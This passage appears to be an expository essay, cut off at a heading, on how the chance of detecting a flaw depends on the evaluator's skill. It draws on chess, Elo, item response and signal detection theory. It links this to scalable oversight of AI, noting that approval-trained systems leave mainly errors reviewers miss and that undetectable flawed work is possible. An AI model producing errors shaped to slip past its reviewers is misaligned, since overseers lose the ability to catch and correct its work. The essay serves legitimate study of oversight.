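# How the detectability of a flawed action depends on the evaluator's skill

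## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Some mistakes are obvious to almost anyone, and others only to an expert, so the chance that somebody notices a mistake depends on both the mistake and the observer's skill. An old chess trap is an example. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 d6 4.Nc3 Bg4 5.h3 Bh5, White takes a pawn with the knight (6.Nxe5), which lets Black's bishop capture the queen. If Black takes the queen, a beginner watching the game will probably approve, since the queen is the most powerful piece. A master will object at once, because White's bishop then gives check, the black king has only one square to go to, and a knight delivers checkmate. Black should have taken the knight instead, and would then have been only a pawn behind.

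Many levels of skill lie between the beginner and the master. Can we express the chance of detecting a flawed action as a function of the evaluator's skill? For the capture of the queen, an answer would give the share of players at each playing strength who object to the move. For a bug in a program or a gap in a proof, it would give the share of programmers or mathematicians at each skill level who detect the flaw, provided that their skill can first be measured on a scale.

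### Flaws, hits and false alarms

A *flaw* is an action, or a step in a piece of work, that is wrong by a standard independent of the evaluator. The standard has to be independent because if "wrong" meant "what experts object to", experts would catch every flaw by definition and there would be nothing to measure. The *evaluator* is the person or program that judges whether an action is flawed.

When an evaluator judges a mixture of flawed and sound items, the *hit rate* is the share of flawed items that the evaluator flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the evaluator wrongly flags. A hit rate means little alone, because an evaluator who flags everything scores 100%. For example, *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes tests of 15 language models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without.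 The most common failure was to call both notes wrong. On one of the test sets, in an average of 38% of these failures, the model had marked the relevant sentence as wrong in both notes. If only the flawed notes were scored, those answers would count as hits.

The false-alarm rate also differs from the share of complaints that are unfounded, though the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the evidence on Anthropic's language model Mythos Preview, includes the model's search for security flaws in curl, a heavily audited code library. The model found one real flaw, of low severity, and reported four false positives. Four of its five complaints were therefore unfounded, yet curl's maintainers remarked on how few false positives there were. These are consistent because the false-alarm rate divides the four false positives by all the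 sound code the model examined.

The *detection curve* is the hit rate as a function of evaluator skill, at a stated false-alarm rate. A flaw's *subtlety threshold* is the skill at which its detection curve reaches 50%. In an invented example, 15% of players rated 1000 object to the capture of the queen, as do 50% of players rated 1300 and 98% of players rated 2000, and each group also objects to 5% of sound moves. The subtlety threshold of the capture is then 1300 at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The percentages describe groups, since a single player shown the move once either objects or does not.

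These definitions don't require the curve to rise, and some flaws may have no threshold, because nearly everybody sees them or nobody does. An evaluator's sense of having checked properly also can't replace a count of hits. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent as it wrote code. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but the share of defects they found varied widely between tasks.

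*Severity* is how much harm a flaw does, which is separate from how hard the flaw is to see. Putting the queen where a pawn can take it for nothing is a severe mistake that anyone who knows the rules can see. Black's retreat 5...Bh5, one move before the capture of the queen in the trap, is a milder mistake that is hard to see. It need lose no more than a pawn, but to understand why it is an error, one has to foresee White's offer of the queen, the checkmate that follows if Black accepts, and the pawn White keeps if Black declines. Capturing the queen loses the whole game, yet recognizing that mistake requires less foresight. Very strong players miss such mild flaws. The grandmaster Akiba Rubinstein fell twice, in 1928 and 1930, into a trap that loses a pawn for Black and is now named after him. A study that sorts its defects into "major" and "minor" has therefore sorted them by severity,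 and its readers cannot assume that the minor ones were harder to find.

### Avoiding, noticing, explaining and exploiting

Studies of error often measure one ability and draw conclusions about another. Four abilities need to be kept separate: avoiding an error in one's own work, noticing it in someone else's, locating it and saying what is wrong, and exploiting it.

Records of chess games mostly show how well players avoid errors, not whether they would object to the same errors in someone else's play. A player may avoid a blunder without ever having considered it, or make one in a hurry that would have been obvious while watching another game. The same limit applies to programs that imitate human players. *Maia-2* (2024) presents a neural network that predicts the move a human of a given rating would play. It calls the network's treatment of a position "transitional" if the network predicts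 an inferior move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above. That rating closely resembles a subtlety threshold, but it concerns choosing a move rather than judging one. In programming, there is some evidence that writing code and finding errors in it are partly separate skills. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) cites studies from 2005 and 2008 which suggest that good debuggers are usually good programmers, but good programmers are not always good debuggers.

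Noticing an error is also different from locating it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested language models that had solved a school mathematics problem wrongly on three separate tasks, which were saying that the solution contains an error, naming the first wrong step, and producing a correct solution. Of the three models tested, the one that recognised the fewest of its own errors corrected about the same share of its errors as the one that recognised the most. Li suggests that a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without recognising the mistake. The models are now old and were checking their own work, so the rates matter little here, but the distinction between the tasks still applies.

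Locating an error may be the harder part. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) relies on a 2024 finding by Tyen and colleagues that language models could repair an error once shown where it was, but could not reliably find it. Two of Li's three models did worse when given a location, but the locations were the models' own guesses, so this result hardly contradicts the 2024 finding. The clinical notes show the reverse gap, with models that find the right sentence but misjudge it. The same evaluator can therefore have quite different hit rates depending on whether it is asked only if there is an error or where the error is.

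Exploiting a flaw means turning it to one's advantage, as a chess player does by punishing a bad move or an attacker does by using a weakness in a computer system. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox within two weeks. The company then gave the model the bugs it had submitted and asked for working attacks. In several hundred attempts, the model produced them for two of the bugs. Its successor, Mythos Preview, was much better at attacks, but its ability to find vulnerabilities may not have jumped in the same way. Epoch AI could not establish how much that ability had improved, because companies had also begun to spend far more on the search.

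The two abilities are still connected, at least in chess. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, reason that a bad move is harder to recognise if most of the opponent's replies fail to punish it. A player who cannot find a reply that punishes the move has less reason to think it was bad.

### The chess vocabulary

An *Elo rating* is a skill number fitted to a player's results. Count a win as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player whose rating is D points above the opponent's then has an expected score of

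1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating, about 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, and about 0.91 with a lead of 400. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced it, and 1500 on one website may not represent the same skill as 1500 on another. As a rough guide, Anderson and colleagues put most amateurs between 1000 and 2000 and the world's best players above 2500 or 2600.

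An *engine* is a program that plays chess by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. The best engines are far stronger than any human. Engines usually score positions in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, so a score of +100 means that White's advantage is worth roughly one extra pawn. Centipawns are a poor measure of how serious a mistake is, because a move that gives up 300 centipawns in an even game will often lose it, whereas a player who is ahead by 1,500 can give up 300 and still win easily. Many analysts therefore convert the engine's score into a *win probability*, an estimate of the player's chance of winning from that position, and judge a move by how much it lowers that probability.

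In ordinary chess talk, a *blunder* is a bad mistake. Research needs a more precise definition. One common definition counts every move that lowers an engine's evaluation of the player's position by more than a chosen cut-off. The cut-off is a convention, and the evaluation is an estimate. Anderson and colleagues point out that an engine may score one move higher than another when both lead to the same result, in which case it is hard to call the lower-scored move an error.

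They used the other way, which relies on chess being a finite game. If both sides play perfectly, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A blunder is a move that worsens this outcome for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw. Nobody can work out the perfect-play outcome for most positions, but computers have done so for every position with few pieces, by working backwards from positions where the game is over. The resulting table is called a *tablebase*. Anderson and colleagues used one for positions with up to six pieces, and seven-piece tablebases already existed in 2016.

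A tablebase grades moves with certainty, but only in the last phase of a game and only by whether they change the theoretical result. By that standard, a player in a lost position cannot blunder, and a move that keeps a theoretical draw counts as sound even if it makes the defence very difficult. An engine can grade every move in every position, but its grades are not guaranteed to be right.

### Why chess, code and proofs

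Drawing a detection curve requires a scale of skill for the horizontal axis and a way of knowing which items are flawed. Few kinds of work offer both. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and its examples are proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. Chess is also crisp, and its ratings provide a scale of skill.

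Those ratings are by some way the best measure of skill in the three fields. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia networks for imitating human players, describes the single rating scale as robust in practice for categorising players. The standard of correctness in chess is weaker than the measure of skill, because it is exact where a tablebase applies but approximate everywhere else. Ratings are also limited because they measure how well people play, not how well they judge other people's moves. Experiments have to establish whether a player rated 1800 is better at judging moves than a player rated 1500, and by how much.

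In code, the standard is fairly good but the measure of skill is poor. A program has a specification, and a test can show that the program violates it, although a test reveals only the failures it triggers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants tested the code and looked at its results, but a silent defect could still escape them because they never ran the particular check that would have revealed it. Researchers often avoid this problem by using *planted flaws*, which they insert on purpose so that they can count how many an evaluator finds. *Natural flaws*, which an author made by mistake, are more realistic, but no one can be sure of having a full list of them. Programming contest sites such as Codeforces give participants Elo-type ratings of skill, but programmers who don't enter contests have no such rating. For them, studies rely on cruder measures such as years of experience, job titles,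 or whether someone is a student or a professional, and two people with ten years of experience may differ widely in skill.

If a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check each step, which makes the standard for correctness as exact as any available. Most mathematicians write in prose, however, and whether a missing step is a gap or a reasonable abbreviation then depends partly on the intended reader, so the standard is not fully independent of the evaluator. Skill is again harder to measure, because degrees and course grades sort people into a few broad classes and are weak evidence of how well they read other people's arguments.

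### Why researchers on AI oversight ask

People who supervise AI systems may be less skilled than the systems at the work they are supervising. This problem is usually called scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). How much a weaker evaluator misses therefore matters in practice, but theories of oversight tend to assume an answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a judge chooses between the answers of two consultants, at least one of whom is more capable than the judge. The theory assumes that accuracy is the same increasing function of capability for all three. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the chance of successful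 oversight as a function of the Elo scores of the overseer and the system overseen.

Bowkis and colleagues add a reason to care about the shape of the curve as well as its average height. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a reviewer's hit rate on ordinary human mistakes would overstate their hit rate on work by a system trained this way. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure the size of this effect. They also expect AI agents to make errors that people do not make. For example, an agent might write a test for hidden goals in another AI model and name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Anyone could easily fix that, but a reviewer whose skill comes from years of human mistakes might never think to check the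 file name.

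## Mathematical models of skill and detection

Fitting a detection curve to data requires a formula with a few adjustable numbers, and two bodies of theory provide its components. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate candidates' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. The international PISA comparisons of schoolchildren rely on it. Signal detection theory comes from research on perception and provides separate measures of how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they say "yes".

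### One curve for each flaw

Treat a flaw as an exam question and the evaluator as a candidate. Write θ for the evaluator's skill and b for the difficulty of seeing the flaw, both on the same scale. Suppose that looking at the work leaves the evaluator with a degree of suspicion equal to θ − b plus a random disturbance, which covers luck, attention and anything else that varies between occasions. The evaluator flags the work if the total is above zero. The chance of a flag is then the chance that the disturbance exceeds b − θ. If the disturbance follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, this chance is

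P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The slope of the curve, a, is large when the disturbance is small. *Item Response Theory*, a review by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), describes the same construction with a normal disturbance, which gives almost the same S-shaped curve.

The odds of catching the flaw, meaning the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it, are e^(a(θ − b)), so each extra point of skill multiplies the odds by the same factor. The odds are even when θ equals b, which makes b the flaw's subtlety threshold. The probability curve is steepest there, with a slope of a/4. If a is the same for every flaw, this is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a varies between flaws, it is the two-parameter logistic model.

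### The Elo formula as a special case

The Elo formula is also a logistic model. Since 10 = e^(ln 10), the expected score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) equals σ(D × ln 10 / 400). The slope is therefore about 0.00576 per rating point, and the opponent's rating takes the place of b. Applying the formula to detection means giving the flaw a rating and counting a catch as a win for the evaluator.

If a flaw has a threshold of 1600 and detection follows the Elo slope, evaluators rated 1200 catch it 9% of the time, those rated 1600 catch it 50% of the time, and those rated 2000 catch it 91% of the time. If the slope is half as steep and the threshold is unchanged, the figures are 24%, 50% and 76%. Replacing a 1200 evaluator with a 2000 evaluator therefore cuts the share of misses from 91% to 9% under the steeper curve, but only from 76% to 24% under the shallower one.

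The slope of the Elo curve is partly a matter of definition, so it may not describe how detection improves with skill. According to *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023), a player's rating changes after each game in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. Ratings therefore spread out until a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. A different constant in the formula would only have changed the size of a rating point. Arpad Elo's original system used the normal distribution, and according to *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026), the logistic curve was adopted later because it was easier to compute. Once game results have fixed the size of a rating point, however, only an experiment can establish the slope for detecting a flaw.

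There are reasons to expect the curve for a single judgment to differ from Elo's. A game contains dozens of decisions, and a small advantage on each can add up to a large advantage in the result, which suggests that the curve for a single judgment is shallower. But some flaws depend on one piece of knowledge that most players acquire at about the same stage, and the curves for detecting those flaws could be steeper than Elo's. The same doubt applies to the Elo scores that Engels and colleagues use to model the oversight of AI systems.

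The slope can be tested without knowing how hard each flaw is. If two players judge the same flaw independently, then under the logistic model the odds that only the stronger player catches it, rather than only the weaker one, are e^(a × their difference in rating). The difficulty b cancels out. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) uses this cancellation to derive the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, the basis of modern Elo ratings, from the Rasch model. A researcher could therefore pool easy and hard flaws that share a slope and keep only those that exactly one of the two players caught. If the players are 400 points apart and Elo's slope holds, the stronger player should have caught ten out of every eleven of these flaws. With half the slope, the stronger player should have caught about three out of four.

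### Floors and ceilings

The curves so far run from 0% to 100%, but real ones may not. A player who sees nothing wrong with a bad move may still object to it, just as the same player objects to some sound moves, and a very strong player can be careless. An extended formula allows for both:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here c is the floor and d is the ceiling. In a multiple-choice exam, the floor is roughly the chance of guessing the right answer. In detection, the natural floor is the false-alarm rate, because an evaluator who cannot see the flaw will flag a flawed item about as often as a sound one.

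When the model has a floor and a ceiling, b is the skill level at which the detection probability is halfway between them, which need not be 50%. For example, if b is 1600, the floor is 5% and the slope is Elo's, the subtlety threshold is about 1620 with a ceiling of 90% and about 1860 with a ceiling of 60%. With a ceiling below 50%, the flaw has no threshold, because no evaluator, however skilled, has a 50% chance of detecting it. A study that reports b as the threshold can therefore be wrong by hundreds of points if even experts often miss the flaw.

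A low ceiling can also mean that the supposed flaw is not a flaw. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted this four-parameter formula to the answers of 114 language models on about 19,000 test questions to find questions whose official answers were wrong. Stronger models tend to disagree with a wrong official answer, which lowers the fitted ceiling. But the ceiling alone was unreliable. One question with a wrong official answer received a fitted ceiling of 0.73, although a curve that fell towards zero fitted the answers better. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, with the ceiling forced to 1 and then to 0, and compared the fits. Of the 200 questions that this comparison marked as most suspect, 95% had wrong official answers.

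That figure should be treated with some caution, because a language model decided which official answers were wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models. The method relies on disagreement between strong models and the official answer, so strong models are not a fully independent check on it. Even so, if the best evaluators in a detection study all pass an item that the researchers count as flawed, the researchers should recheck the item before concluding that the flaw is subtle.

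### Sensitivity and the readiness to flag

Item response theory usually scores an answer as right or wrong, and a detection study that applies it only to flawed items does not measure the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory includes sound items too, and assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion in the evaluator. Across sound items, suspicion follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Across flawed items, it follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a higher mean, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The evaluator flags every item that arouses suspicion above a cut-off called the *criterion*.

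Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and let z be the reverse operation, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.645. If the criterion is k, the false-alarm rate is Φ(−k) and the hit rate is Φ(d′ − k). Applying z to both and subtracting removes k:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well an evaluator separates flawed from sound items, regardless of how readily they flag items. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) uses an example in which d′ is 2 and the criterion is 0.5, which gives 93% hits and 31% false alarms. If the same evaluator became more cautious and moved the criterion to 1.5, the rates would fall to 69% and 7%, but d′ would still be 2.

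The formula gives the hit rate for a given sensitivity (d′) and false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an evaluator with no sensitivity (d′ = 0) has a hit rate of 5%. The hit rate rises to 26% at a d′ of 1, 64% at a d′ of 2, and 91% at a d′ of 3.

One hypothetical code reviewer, Ana, flags 60% of flawed changes and 40% of sound ones. Another, Ben, flags 50% of flawed changes and 5% of sound ones. Ana has the higher hit rate, but Ben has the higher d′ (1.64, compared with 0.51 for Ana). If Ana raised her criterion until she flagged only 5% of sound changes, her hit rate would fall to 13%. If Ben lowered his until he flagged 40% of them, his hit rate would rise to 92%. Given one flawed and one sound change and asked which is flawed, Ana would choose correctly 64% of the time and Ben 88%.

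In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that this remained a mystery until researchers traced it partly to differences in criterion. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low criterion first, and to re-examine the suspicious ones with a high criterion.

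Percentage correct does not separate an evaluator's skill from a bias toward one answer. *Deceptively simple* points out that in lie detection, someone who tends to believe everything will score well whenever most of the statements are true. Similarly, if 1% of code changes are flawed, a reviewer who approves all of them without reading is right 99% of the time.

### When d′ is the wrong measure

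The sensitivity formula assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread particularly doubtful. It is unlikely to hold for flaws, because a set of flaws usually includes both glaring and subtle ones, so suspicion will vary more across them than across sound items. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the criterion and cannot be used to compare evaluators whose criteria differ.

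Researchers cannot test the assumptions with yes-or-no judgments, because each evaluator supplies only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. They can instead ask for ratings, for example from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly flawed). Each boundary between neighbouring ratings serves as a separate criterion, so six ratings give five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting z of the hit rate against z of the false-alarm rate gives a straight line if the distributions are normal, and the line has a slope of 1 if their spreads are also equal. The untransformed plot is the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. The area under it measures sensitivity without depending on any one criterion, and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

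Suspicion may not come in degrees. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* describes a rival family of "threshold models" from memory research, in which a person either recognises an item or guesses. Many flaws might work this way. For example, a reviewer might either see that a loop runs one step too far or have no idea that anything is wrong. In the simplest version, an evaluator who truly detects a share p of flaws and guesses on the rest has a hit rate of p + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate. This is the item response formula with a floor, and with the ceiling set to 1. On this model, Ben truly detects 47% of the flaws. Raising his false-alarm rate to 40% would lift his hit rate only to 68%, because the extra flags are guesses, whereas signal detection theory predicts 92%. Researchers can test which prediction is closer by collecting ratings or by instructing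 the same evaluators to be more or less strict.

### When flaws are rare

Even a good evaluator's flags are mostly wrong if few items are flawed. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 code changes are flawed, or 1%. Ben flags 50 of these and 495 of the 9,900 sound changes, so 9% of his flags are right. Ana flags 60 flawed changes and 3,960 sound ones, so 1.5% of her flags are right. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 and a 5% false-alarm rate would still be wrong on more than four out of five flags.

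The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. If f is the share of items that are flawed, the share of flags that are right is

f × hit rate / (f × hit rate + (1 − f) × false-alarm rate).

Gutiérrez (2026) derives a version of this result in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* for networks of people and language models that criticise one another's statements. If 1% of items are flawed, the hit rate must be 99 times the false-alarm rate for half of the flags to be right. An evaluator who catches half the flaws can therefore flag only one sound item in 200, which requires a d′ of about 2.6.

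In experiments, researchers often make a third or a half of the items flawed to collect enough data. The hit rate and false-alarm rate from these experiments can carry over to real work if evaluators keep the same criterion, but the share of flags that are right cannot.

### A detection curve at a stated false-alarm rate

The two theories combine naturally if sensitivity grows with skill. At a given false-alarm rate, which fixes the criterion k, the detection curve is

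hit rate = Φ(d′(θ) − k),

where d′(θ) is the sensitivity of an evaluator with skill θ to the flaw in question. The simplest choice is a straight line. Suppose that sensitivity rises by 1 for every 400 rating points, and that the flaw has a threshold of 1600 at 5% false alarms. The table gives the hit rates at that false-alarm rate and at two others.

| False-alarm rate | Rated 1200 | Rated 1600 | Rated 2000 | Subtlety threshold |
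|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 25% | 62% | about 1870 |
| 5% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 1600 |
| 20% | 42% | 79% | 96% | about 1280 |

The threshold varies by almost 600 points across the rows, even though the flaw and the players are the same, so a threshold means little without its false-alarm rate. The model also explains the floor, because sensitivity reaches zero at a rating of about 940. Players below that level flag the flaw as often as they flag sound moves. Sensitivity would have to grow by about 1.3 per 400 points for the 5% curve to be as steep as Elo's.

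Comparisons between groups are misleading if the groups' criteria differ. If novices and experts are equally sensitive to a flaw, with a d′ of 1, but novices flag 5% of sound items and experts flag 20%, the novices' hit rate is 26% and the experts' is 56%. A plot of hit rate against experience would then rise steeply, although the experts are no better at telling flawed items from sound ones. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) raises the same objection to comparing the difficulty of face pairs for students and forensic examiners. The comparison is not valid if one group is more willing to answer "different person".

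Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, built a combined model of this kind. They extended signal detection theory to items whose difficulty is unknown, and applied it to face-perception tasks done by visually impaired people. They prefer it to item response theory for tasks in which people choose from a set of options, because it represents the choice explicitly. Having players pick the worse of two moves would be such a task.

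### What data the models need

If skill is measured outside the experiment, as a chess rating is, the basic logistic model has only two unknowns for each flaw, its threshold and its slope. Hit rates at two levels of skill determine both. In the invented figures for the capture of the queen, 15% of players rated 1000 and 50% of players rated 1300 objected. The threshold is therefore 1300. The natural logarithm of the odds rises from −1.73 to 0 over 300 points, so the slope is 0.0058 per point, very close to Elo's. Testing the model requires a third group, because some logistic curve passes through any two such points. At a rating of 2000, the fitted curve predicts 98%, which matches the invented figure, whereas 80% would have counted against the model.

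A floor and a ceiling add two more unknowns. Evidence about the floor comes from evaluators far below the threshold, and evidence about the ceiling comes from those far above it, so a study of mid-level professionals provides little information about either.

In fields without a rating system, researchers have to estimate skill and difficulty from the same judgments, which leaves the scale partly arbitrary. As Land and Bikel explain, adding 100 to every skill and every difficulty changes none of the predicted probabilities, and neither does doubling them all if the slopes are halved. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, such as an average skill of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates objects designed by AI models through head-to-head contests, fixes the average at 1000. A reviewer's skill score of 1.5 in one study is not comparable to 1.5 in another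 unless some reviewers or items appear in both. Chen and colleagues note that such overlap is enough. Large school assessments give each pupil only part of the test, and the shared questions put all the pupils on one scale.

Estimated skill can also depend on which flaws an evaluator catches, not only how many. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on questions with different slopes. Missing a flaw that sharply divides strong from weak evaluators counts for more than missing one that almost anybody might overlook. Under the Rasch model, where all slopes are equal, the number of flaws caught determines the estimate, provided that everyone judged the same items.

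### When nobody knows which items are flawed

Everything above assumes that the researchers know which items are flawed. *Label-aggregation* models instead estimate the right answers, the evaluators' skill and the items' difficulty from the judgments alone. *Whose Vote Should Count More*, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, presented one such model, called GLAD, for labelling images. It sets the chance that a labeller is right about an image at σ(αβ), where α is the labeller's skill and 1/β is the image's difficulty. The program starts with provisional values for skill and difficulty, calculates how probable each label is, re-estimates the values from those probabilities, and repeats until the values settle. As a result, judgments from labellers who tend to agree with other reliable labellers count for more.

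In one test, paid online workers sorted 160 photographs into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles. GLAD's labels agreed with two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a simple majority vote. The task was hard, and labelling every smile as social would have scored 64%, because the experts had put 102 of the photographs in that class.

GLAD's formula suits ambiguous images better than tempting mistakes. As an image becomes harder, every labeller's accuracy moves towards 50%, and no one with positive skill falls below that. But most beginners approve the losing move in a chess trap, so their accuracy is far below 50%. If beginners make up most of the panel, the model will probably classify the move as sound and the masters' few objections as errors. GLAD also uses a single accuracy for flawed and sound items, which merges the hit rate with the false-alarm rate.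 An older method by Dawid and Skene keeps these rates separate for each labeller but gives every image the same difficulty.

A deeper problem is identifiability. Reversing every inferred label and the sign of every labeller's skill leaves the observed judgments equally probable, provided the two classes are equally common to begin with. Without known labels, only a prior assumption that most labellers are better than chance rules out the reversed solution. Whitehill and colleagues describe fixing the labels of any images whose true class is known. In code review, planted flaws can serve as these known cases.

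### The assumptions and how to test them

The logistic and signal detection models both place evaluators on a single dimension of skill. One number will misstate the abilities of a programmer who is good at finding security holes but poor at finding errors in numerical code. Researchers can check whether a model with two dimensions predicts the judgments better, or whether detections of some flaws are more strongly correlated than overall skill explains. Land and Bikel found modest departures from a single dimension. Reward models, which developers train to score the answers of other language models, did better than their overall skill predicted on tests of which answer people prefer, and worse on factual and mathematical questions. The typical gap was between 0.2 and 0.5 of a standard deviation of skill.

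The assumption that the curve rises is easier to check, since one can group evaluators by skill and plot each group's hit rate without any formula. If skill must be estimated from the judgments themselves, the grouping should leave out the flaw being tested, because detecting it would otherwise push an evaluator into a higher group. A falling curve may mean the answer key is wrong, as in Land and Bikel's work, but it could also be real, since experts may skip over a familiar-looking step that a novice reads word by word.

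In item response theory, independence means that once an evaluator's skill is known, whether they find one flaw doesn't help predict whether they will find another. Two bugs in the same function will often violate this, because someone who reads that function closely is likely to find both. Chen and colleagues describe tests for pairs of items on which success is still correlated after the model accounts for skill. Researchers who ignore such pairs will count ten related bugs as ten pieces of evidence, when they may be equivalent to closer to three.

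Independence between evaluators matters when several people check the same work. Gutiérrez models a lack of independence as a blind spot, a share of errors that no critic of a given type can see. Suppose 20% of flaws are in the blind spot and each critic catches half of the rest, for an individual hit rate of 40%. Five fully independent critics with that hit rate would together miss about 8% of flaws. With the blind spot, they miss 22.5%, and adding more critics of the same type can't reduce this below 20%. Adding critics also increases false alarms. If each critic independently flags 5% of sound items, about 23% of sound items would be flagged by at least one of the five. If such a blind spot exists, pairs of evaluators should miss the same flaw more often than their separate hit rates predict, even after allowing for differences in difficulty between flaws.

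Finally, the models assume that equally skilled evaluators are equally likely to detect a given flaw, whatever group they belong to. Educational testers call the failure of this assumption *differential item functioning*. For example, a bug that depends on how C handles memory may be obvious to C programmers and obscure to equally good Python programmers. The usual test takes people from the two groups who have the same total score and compares how often they detect each flaw. It only works if most of the flaws are equally hard for equally skilled people in both groups. If every flaw were harder for Python programmers by the same amount, the data would look the same as if Python programmers were less skilled.

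Chen and colleagues warn that item response models usually fail formal tests of fit in large samples, because no simple formula describes real behaviour exactly. A small misfit may not matter if the fitted curve still predicts hit rates to within a few percentage points. The number of judgments needed to check this depends on the precision required.

### Limits from complexity theory

None of these models determines how much skill it should take to detect a particular flaw. Gutiérrez observes that some false claims contain an error of arithmetic or syntax, while detecting others takes about as much expertise as getting the answer right, so checking work is not always easier than producing it. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, has exact results about both extremes.

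Problems in the class NP are at the easy extreme, because every correct "yes" has a short certificate that a fast program can check. Suppose someone claims that a salesman can visit 1,000 towns in under 20,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may be extremely hard, but anyone who can add can check a proposed one. An evaluator far weaker than whoever found the route can therefore spot an error in the total. The opposite claim, that no such route exists, may lack this advantage, because no one knows of a short certificate that would always prove it. Similarly, a single input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but there is generally no equally short proof that a program has none. A chess refutation is often long for a related reason, since it has to answer every defence.

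The probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) theorem, which computer scientists proved in the early 1990s, shows that any proof in a formal system can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. If the claim is true and the rewritten proof is correct, the checker always accepts it. If the claim is false, the checker rejects any purported proof with a probability of at least one half, so ten independent checks let a false claim through less than once in a thousand times. Like programs that verify formal proofs line by line, the checker needs no insight into the subject, but someone must first write the proof formally and convert it. The rejection guarantee applies only to false claims, so the checker may miss a gap in an argument for a true one.

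At the other extreme, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that someone can construct flawed work that no evaluator with bounded computing power can tell from sound work noticeably better than by guessing.

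## Errors in recorded chess games, by rating and position

Recorded chess games contain millions of decisions by players whose ratings are known. They show how much the chance of an error depends on the player's rating and how much on the position, but they do not directly yield a detection curve.

### Blunders in simple endgames

Anderson and colleagues used two collections of games. One held about 200 million games between amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server, and the analysis concentrated on those in which each player had three minutes for all their moves. The other held about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They took the positions with six pieces or fewer from both collections, because their tablebase covered these, and excluded those where no legal move could be a blunder. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

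A position's difficulty can be measured by its *blunder potential*, the chance that someone moving at random would blunder. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is β = b/n. For example, if a player has 20 legal moves and 12 of them would turn a won position into a draw or a loss, the blunder potential is 0.6.

Real players do much better than random. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The sound moves then have a total weight of c(n − b) and the blunders a total weight of b, so the chance of a blunder is b / (c(n − b) + b). Dividing the top and bottom by n gives

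γ = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

Anderson and colleagues found that this formula fits the observed blunder rates quite well when c is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. The table shows the predicted blunder rates.

| Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

The formula is closely related to the Rasch model. The odds of a blunder are β/(1 − β) divided by c, so the logarithm of c represents the player's skill and the logarithm of β/(1 − β) represents the difficulty of the position.

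### How much rating matters

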